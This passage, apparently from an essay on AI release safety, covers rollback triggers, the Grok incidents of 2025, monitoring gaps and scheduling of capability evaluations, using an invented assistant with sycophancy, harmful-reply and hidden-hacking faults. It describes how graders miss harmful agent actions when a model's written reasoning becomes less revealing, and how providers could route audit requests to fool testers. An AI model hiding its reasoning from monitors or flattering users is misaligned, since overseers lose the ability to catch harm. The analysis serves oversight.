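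The base-rate problem applies here too. The 37 suspected changes amount to less than one per endpoint per year, while an hourly check runs 8,760 times a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a customer would get about 88 false alarms a year per endpoint. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Neither method can show what changed or whether the change matters. Switching to a new type of chip can look the same as switching to a new model. Both methods are best used to decide when to run a larger test, such as the customer's full test suite.

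*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also defeat such checks by recognizing unusual test requests and sending only those to the model it claims to serve. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had contract terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it, and they propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

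### Preparing to roll back

A company should decide before each release what will make it withdraw the update, because the people who built it have reasons to wait for more data once an alarm goes off. Each hour of waiting at full release adds about four harmful replies from Fault B and 4,000 conversations with Fault A. The invented assistant's engineers might use these rules.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
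|---|---|---|
| Measured rate of agreement with mistaken claims | 0.5 points above the previous week's average for a day | Software restores the previous version automatically |
| New kind of harmful reply | A reviewer confirms three similar cases in a day | The engineer on duty rolls back without asking permission |
| Fixed prompts that the model must refuse | The model answers one, and a repeat confirms it | The engineer on duty rolls back |
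| User complaints | Twice the usual number for an hour | Someone investigates within 30 minutes |

The engineer on duty should be able to roll back alone, but keeping a version live after a rollback trigger should require approval from a senior person outside the product team. A mistaken rollback deprives users of a few days of improvements, which is usually much less harmful than leaving a bad version in place.

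The earlier version has to be ready for a rollback, so engineers can keep it running on a few servers, send it the fixed prompts every day, and rehearse the switch. They also need to restore the whole combination they tested, including the system prompt, settings, tools and serving software, because running the old weights with the new system prompt creates a version nobody has tested.

Later updates may contain the same fault. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that blocks updates for a period after each rollback, and for longer when bad data caused the problem. They used ordinary prediction models instead of chatbots, and their results were mixed. When retraining was counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary and the rollback improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. This makes sense for a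 model that has to keep up with changing data, because its older version may be badly out of date. But last week's version of an assistant is hardly out of date, and the study counted every error equally, whereas one harmful reply from an assistant can outweigh thousands of small improvements.

When a fault is urgent, it's usually safer to restore the old version first and send the repair through the normal tests than to write a quick fix. Anthropic's late-August repair exposed a worse bug than the one it was meant to remove. A quick edit to the system prompt is reasonable if a full rollback would take a day, as it did with GPT-4o, but engineers should still run the short test suite first. That takes about an hour, in which Fault B would cause about four more harmful replies, while an untested edit could create a new fault in every conversation.

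### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that answers posts publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation. At about 3:15 that morning, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization and bypassed the usual review. xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, which notes that the company had blamed an unauthorized change for a similar incident in February.

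Only monitoring of the live service could have caught this change, because whoever made it bypassed the release process. xAI promised to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's account, and the web page *Groks instructies* has a fuller copy. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to software that fed into Grok added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human and keep people engaged, and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Grok then echoed and amplified the extremist posts it was replying to. In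 a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, xAI stressed that the language model itself was not the cause.

xAI says it tests both the model and the complete Grok service before releasing changes. But this update changed neither the model nor, on purpose, the prompt, and the company doesn't explain which tests it went through. Comparing the exact text that reached the model before and after the update would have revealed the extra instructions immediately.

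Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began to investigate. They switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after they had noticed the problem. With a rule fixed in advance, they could have switched it off first and investigated afterwards. Grok was replying in public to anyone who mentioned it, so people who saw the bad replies could immediately try to provoke more. xAI says it shut Grok off because of growing abuse.

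That night xAI also removed a line from Grok's published prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. Later that week, the company blamed other instructions, which it had identified by experimentally removing lines. The deleted line may have contributed too, but a hurried fix like this can easily miss the real cause.

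xAI was more careful with the later repair. It deleted the old instructions, then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that Grok now handled them properly. By July 15, xAI was editing the prompts again to correct other problems, one of which involved the surname Hitler. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's promise of "further adjustments as needed".

### What a rollback cannot undo

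Grok's posts stayed online after the faulty instructions were gone. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had to remove them separately. xAI couldn't remove screenshots of the posts. Similarly, withdrawing the version that wrote the faulty spreadsheet macro would not have restored the user's data.

Agents make this problem much larger because they act before anyone reads their output. If a faulty version has sent an email, paid an invoice or deleted a folder, rolling back to the old version doesn't undo the action. If it has given a stranger a password, the owner still has to change it.

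Companies can make more actions reversible in advance. An assistant can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and ask for confirmation before it spends money. It should also record every action and the model version that took it, so that after a rollback the company can find the people affected and tell them what happened. The email delay helps when a user notices the mistake or an automatic monitor flags it at once, but not when a fault takes three days to discover.

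Saved memories can carry a fault's effects into the restored version. Suppose Fault A led the assistant to agree that a user's harmless mole was cancer and to save this as a fact about the user. The restored version will read that memory and may repeat the claim. If each memory includes the version number of the model that wrote it, engineers can remove or recheck the memories from the faulty version.

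### What monitoring misses

Monitoring is likely to reveal Fault C, the hidden capability, only after someone has used it. A skilled attacker can disguise the requests as ordinary work or spread them over many accounts, and may need to succeed only once. Even if a grader flags the conversation within minutes, the attacker already has the answer, so a rollback protects only against later attackers.

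The company cannot monitor some traffic. Business customers may forbid it to read or keep their conversations, and OpenAI's search for unknown faults covers only users whose settings allow it. If Fault B appeared mainly in a hospital's private version of the assistant, the company's graders might never be run on a case. The company could offer such customers graders that run on the customers' own systems and return only daily counts, but staff would then have no conversations to read when a count rose.

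Graders of agents often rely on a model's written reasoning, which is less likely to reveal misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor. A change of this kind can hide a rise in harmful actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions a day and graders catch 90% of them. If an update raises the total to 150 and makes the reasoning less revealing, so that graders catch only 60%, they still report 90 cases a day. Planted examples would reveal the lower catch rate only if they imitated the new model's way of reasoning. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by also checking records of what the agent did, such as which files it opened and where it sent data, because those records don't depend on its written reasoning.

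## Running slow evaluations on a schedule

A six-week evaluation can't finish between weekly updates, but testers can evaluate one version while the company releases others. The company then has to justify applying the result to versions the testers never saw. Whether it can depends on how far the tested version was from being dangerous and how fast the model is improving.

### Testing a frozen version

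1. Copy the live version completely, including its weights, system prompt, settings, tools and serving software. This copy is the snapshot.
2. Give the testers the snapshot for the whole evaluation, on servers that receive no updates. Add a variant without refusals or filters, so that they measure what the model can do and not only how well its safeguards hold.
3. Record how each later release differs from the snapshot, and run the short test suite on every one.
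4. When the results arrive, write down which later versions they cover, why, and when that coverage ends.
5. Start the next evaluation early enough for its results to arrive before that date.

If the testers' copy received the weekly updates too, their findings would describe several different models. An attack might work in week two and fail in week four, and nobody would know whether an update had stopped it or it had only worked by chance the first time.

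The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet some duties under the EU's AI Act, permits a similar argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that it knows well. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, but one that was on sale before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also qualify. A company that relied on such a model might be comparing its new version with one that never had a slow evaluation.

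### How much margin the schedule needs

Suppose the engineers freeze one snapshot on day 0 and another *I* weeks later, and each evaluation takes *T* weeks. The second set of results arrives *I* + *T* weeks after day 0, and until then the company has to rely on the first set.

Let *m* be the first snapshot's score on a test of some dangerous ability, *L* the score at which the ability becomes dangerous, and *g* the number of points the model is expected to gain each week. The model stays below the danger threshold for the whole period if *m* + *g*(*I* + *T*) < *L*. Testers also tend to draw out less than a determined attacker eventually could. If *e* is an estimate of what they missed, the condition becomes

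*L* − *m* > *g*(*I* + *T*) + *e*.

The distance to the threshold must exceed the growth expected during the interval between tests and the test itself, plus an allowance for ability the test misses. The estimate of the growth rate, *g*, should be cautious, such as the fastest rate in any past quarter.

Suppose the invented assistant scores 30 on a hacking test with a danger threshold of 60, so its margin is 30 points. It gains at most one point a week, an evaluation takes six weeks, and testers usually underestimate its ability by about five points.

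| Time between snapshots | How long the first result must last | Margin needed | Is 30 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 17 points | Yes |
| 13 weeks | 19 weeks | 24 points | Yes |
| 26 weeks | 32 weeks | 37 points | No |

A quarterly schedule works here and a half-yearly one doesn't. The interval has to stay below 19 weeks.

If the assistant's true ability keeps growing by one point a week, it will reach the threshold and become dangerous in week 25, however often the company tests it. On the quarterly schedule, the second result arrives in week 19 and should show a score of about 43 for the version frozen in week 13. The company then has six weeks to strengthen its safeguards or stop releasing more capable versions. If the score is only 35, growth has been slower than expected and the company has more time.

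The EU Code also requires a safety margin, which must account for improvements after the assessment, abilities the evaluation failed to draw out, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. The first two correspond to *g*(*I* + *T*) and *e*. The Code doesn't set a number or a formula, so each company has to justify its own.

### When an ability jumps

The calculation assumes steady growth. On the quarterly schedule, the assistant needs 24 points of margin and has 30, so the schedule is safe only if any unexpected gain is less than six points. If new training in week 1 adds ten points, the model reaches the threshold in week 15, but the next results don't arrive until week 19. For those four weeks, the company is running a dangerous model while its latest evaluation shows enough margin. A jump of 30 points would make the model dangerous on the day of the update.

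Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its analysis.

Engineers can reduce the danger by starting evaluations when certain events occur, as well as on a schedule. For example, if the weekly test suite shows a gain of more than three points in one update, they could freeze that version at once and hold it back from the public while they evaluate it. They should do the same after new training in biology or hacking, even if the weekly scores stay flat.

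An ability can also jump without an update. If someone finds a better way to get an old model to plan an attack, *e* was too small all along, and every evaluation that relied on it needs to be reviewed.

### Anthropic's changing timetable

Anthropic has revised its evaluation timetable several times, partly because it couldn't measure the quantities that such a schedule depends on. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, was published in September 2023. It required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. It also required one every three months, to catch improvements made after the initial training. The evaluations were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from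 danger. Since effective compute could grow fourfold between tests, this left room for a further 1.5-fold increase during a test.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. The delay hardly mattered, because even if effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would grow less than 2% in three days.

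More seriously, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model was low. Testing more often leaves less time for a model's capabilities to grow between tests, but this case still illustrates that testers miss more when they are rushed.

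Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Whether the longer interval is worthwhile depends on how fast the model improves. For the invented assistant, moving from 13 weeks to 26 would add 13 points of expected growth, while even perfect testing would recover only the five points that testers now miss.

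Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on past observations and rough predictions. The 2024 policy dropped the figure and called for informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. That was more honest than keeping a number nobody could measure, but it made the safety margin harder for outsiders to check.

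In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which assess the company's models and safeguards together every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis in two cases:

- when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public
- within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those it has analyzed.

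The models that Anthropic has already analyzed serve as a fixed baseline, which protects against gradual drift. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly".

Version 3.3, from May 2026, refined these rules for notices between reports. Version 3.4, from July, lets a Risk Report describe the company's models as they were on a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice. Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the newest version on December 2.

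With six months between reports and a 30-day lag, the newest model a report must cover could be seven months old when the next one appears. The invented assistant would have been updated about 30 times in that period. The August report covered the period to July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

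Faster progress makes any fixed interval riskier. The policy illustrates normal progress as a ninefold increase in effective compute, and a doubled rate as an 81-fold increase over the same period. If that period is a year, normal progress gives threefold growth in six months. A sixfold buffer would then leave room for one more doubling, enough for a test lasting almost four months. At the doubled rate, compute grows ninefold in six months, which exceeds the buffer before the next test begins. The company would have to go back to testing every three months and finish each test within about eight weeks.

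Anthropic's policy calls for its strictest precautions at the doubled rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing from November 10 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". In a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that that model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic was right not to wait for a model that clearly met it, because a company that knows its tests lag behind its models has to act on its forecast.

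### What an update triggers

Several laws and company frameworks combine a calendar with rules about particular changes.

| Rule | What an update can trigger | What the calendar triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A full risk assessment and an updated report before release, if the change materially undermines the earlier case for safety | An updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
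| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report by the time of release, if the company has substantially modified the model | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | A public risk analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed | A Risk Report every three to six months |

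The EU Code has the strictest timing rules. More training, additional tools and longer thinking time can count as material changes. A company that deliberately makes such a change must finish the assessment before putting the new version on the market, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. The EU's AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report immediately. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying legal duties on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

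California's SB 53 gives companies more discretion. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, and it must publish a report, but it doesn't have to wait for a slow evaluation. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has moved away from fixed intervals. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released to outside users, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

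These rules are partly circular, like OpenAI's rule for small updates, because they rely on words such as "material", "substantial" and "meaningful". The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring quick evaluations at points chosen in advance, such as after a set amount of time or training. A weekly test suite could serve this purpose. But if the suite misses a new ability, the full assessment might not happen until the next six-month report.

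In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 added voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines could make it harder for a company to ignore its own testing schedule, but they don't set how often it must test.

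### Regular reports or a test before every release

The main argument for testing before every release is that the company can still prevent harm at that point. Once users depend on a new version, withdrawing it is disruptive, and an attacker may already have used it. A regular report can also miss a model released the day after its cutoff. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could schedule its launches just after the cutoff, although rules such as Anthropic's notices make this harder.

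A rule requiring a test before each release will produce short tests unless the company delays every weekly version. Outside testers already report getting days instead of weeks. Testing on a regular schedule gives them an amount of time that doesn't shrink when a launch date moves, and lets them study the combined effect of many small updates.

Regular reports can also cover risks that don't come from a new model. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its safeguards. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A test of the model alone would not have found the gap, because the model was working normally and the filters around it weren't running. But the gap continued for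 about two months after Anthropic's first Risk Report in February, so regular reports don't guarantee quick discovery.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports because they cover models in internal use and explain why the company decided to proceed. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't for the August report.

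Opponents of compulsory six-month reports can argue that a fixed deadline takes safety staff away from more useful research. Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule partly supports this argument, since its teams had less time to improve their methods. The people who can write a good risk assessment would often otherwise be designing better tests.

The EU Code makes considerable allowance for this. A company can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It can also cover several related models in one report. Anthropic chose a three-to-six-month schedule for itself after finding three months too short, which suggests that at least one large developer considers six months workable. The objection is stronger against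 a long report that repeats old findings than against the evaluations themselves, which a company needs anyway to know whether its model is safe.

The best policy is probably to require a slow evaluation before release when an update could plausibly give the model a dangerous ability, and to use scheduled evaluations for all other updates. Someone outside the product team should decide which updates need a slow evaluation before release.

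A company can also slow its releases until the tests catch up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety measures could keep pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limit the speed of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also supports "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could start work during training, as Hobbhahn proposes. A pause on public releases alone wouldn't slow the growth of models in internal use.

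### When a bad result arrives late

Suppose the evaluation of version 0 ends on day 42 and the testers report that they got the model to carry out a serious cyberattack. By then, version 6 has replaced version 0. The company should still take the result seriously, because later versions build on earlier ones and updates seldom remove an ability.

If *p* is the probability that the live version has the same fault, *H* the expected harm per day if it does, and *C* the cost per day of restricting the model, the company should restrict it when

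*pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

When a fault is severe, engineers should restrict the live version first and then check whether the fault is still present. If the fault is expected to do 50 times as much harm as the restriction, a 2% chance that it is still present is enough to justify the restriction.

1. If the failed version is still live, restrict or withdraw it immediately. If a newer version has replaced it, restrict the newer one too when the fault is severe.
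2. Repeat the testers' successful attack on the live version. This may take only hours, because the slow part was discovering the attack.
3. If the attack works, keep the restriction until new safeguards have passed a test by people trying to break them.
4. If it fails, give the same testers several days to adapt it before lifting the restriction. A small change to the model may have blocked one attack without removing the ability.
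5. Find every place where the failed version still runs, including business customers' services and internal tools, and close or protect it.
6. Search past conversations for signs that someone has already used the ability.

One failed attempt in the second step is weak evidence that the attack has stopped working. If the attack worked on the old version only 30% of the time and the new version is equally vulnerable, ten attempts in a row would all fail in about 3% of cases, so engineers should try it at least ten times.

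An ordinary rollback may not help, because the previous five versions probably have the fault too. The company would have to return to a version from before the fault appeared, or block the dangerous requests with a filter.

The last step depends on how long the company keeps its records. If it deletes them after 30 days, which is Anthropic's default for its Mythos models, a six-week evaluation would finish after the earliest conversations with the tested version were gone. Keeping every conversation longer would expose more private data, so a reasonable compromise is to keep only those that an automatic filter links to the most dangerous subjects.

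If a study finds a less serious fault, such as the assistant making some users slightly more dependent on it, the company can usually leave the live version in place and fix the fault in one of the next updates. It should still confirm that the fix worked, which may take another slow study.

The rules differ in what they require after a bad result. Under the EU Code, a company that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. If the model has contributed to a serious incident, the company must also send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Anthropic's policy used to imply that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 version removed that language, though the company remains free to pause. They doubt that Anthropic would have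 paused under the old rule, but worry that the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

### How long Fault C stays hidden

Fault C, the hidden capability, enters the invented assistant with version 1 in week 1. The first evaluation began a week earlier, on version 0, so it can't find the fault. The table is based on the assumption that the next evaluation finds it.

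| Schedule | Evaluation that can find Fault C begins | Results arrive | Time the public has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 26 weeks | Week 26 | Week 32 | 31 weeks |
| Every 13 weeks | Week 13 | Week 19 | 18 weeks |
| One after another, every 6 weeks | Week 6 | Week 12 | 11 weeks |
| Triggered by version 1, which goes live anyway | Week 1 | Week 7 | 6 weeks |
| Triggered by version 1, which the company holds back | Week 1 | Week 7 | None |

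The trigger helps more than any change to the schedule, but it works only if someone recognizes that version 1 needs a slow evaluation, for example because its training covered computer security.

Experts can also miss the capability. If each evaluation has an independent 80% chance of finding it, the quarterly schedule takes about 21 weeks on average instead of 18, because one evaluation in five misses it and each miss adds 13 weeks. In practice the delay could be longer, since a team that overlooks a technique once may overlook it again. Using different testers for successive evaluations would make repeated mistakes less likely.

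Suppose the quarterly evaluation finds Fault C in version 13. Version 19 is live by then, and the engineers don't know which update introduced the fault. If they have kept every weekly snapshot, they can try the experts' attack on the middle one and keep halving the range. Four tests would trace the fault to version 1. Version 0 is the newest version without it, but going back would undo 19 weeks of improvements and repairs. The company would probably do better to keep version 19, send hacking requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and have attackers test that safeguard before relying on it.
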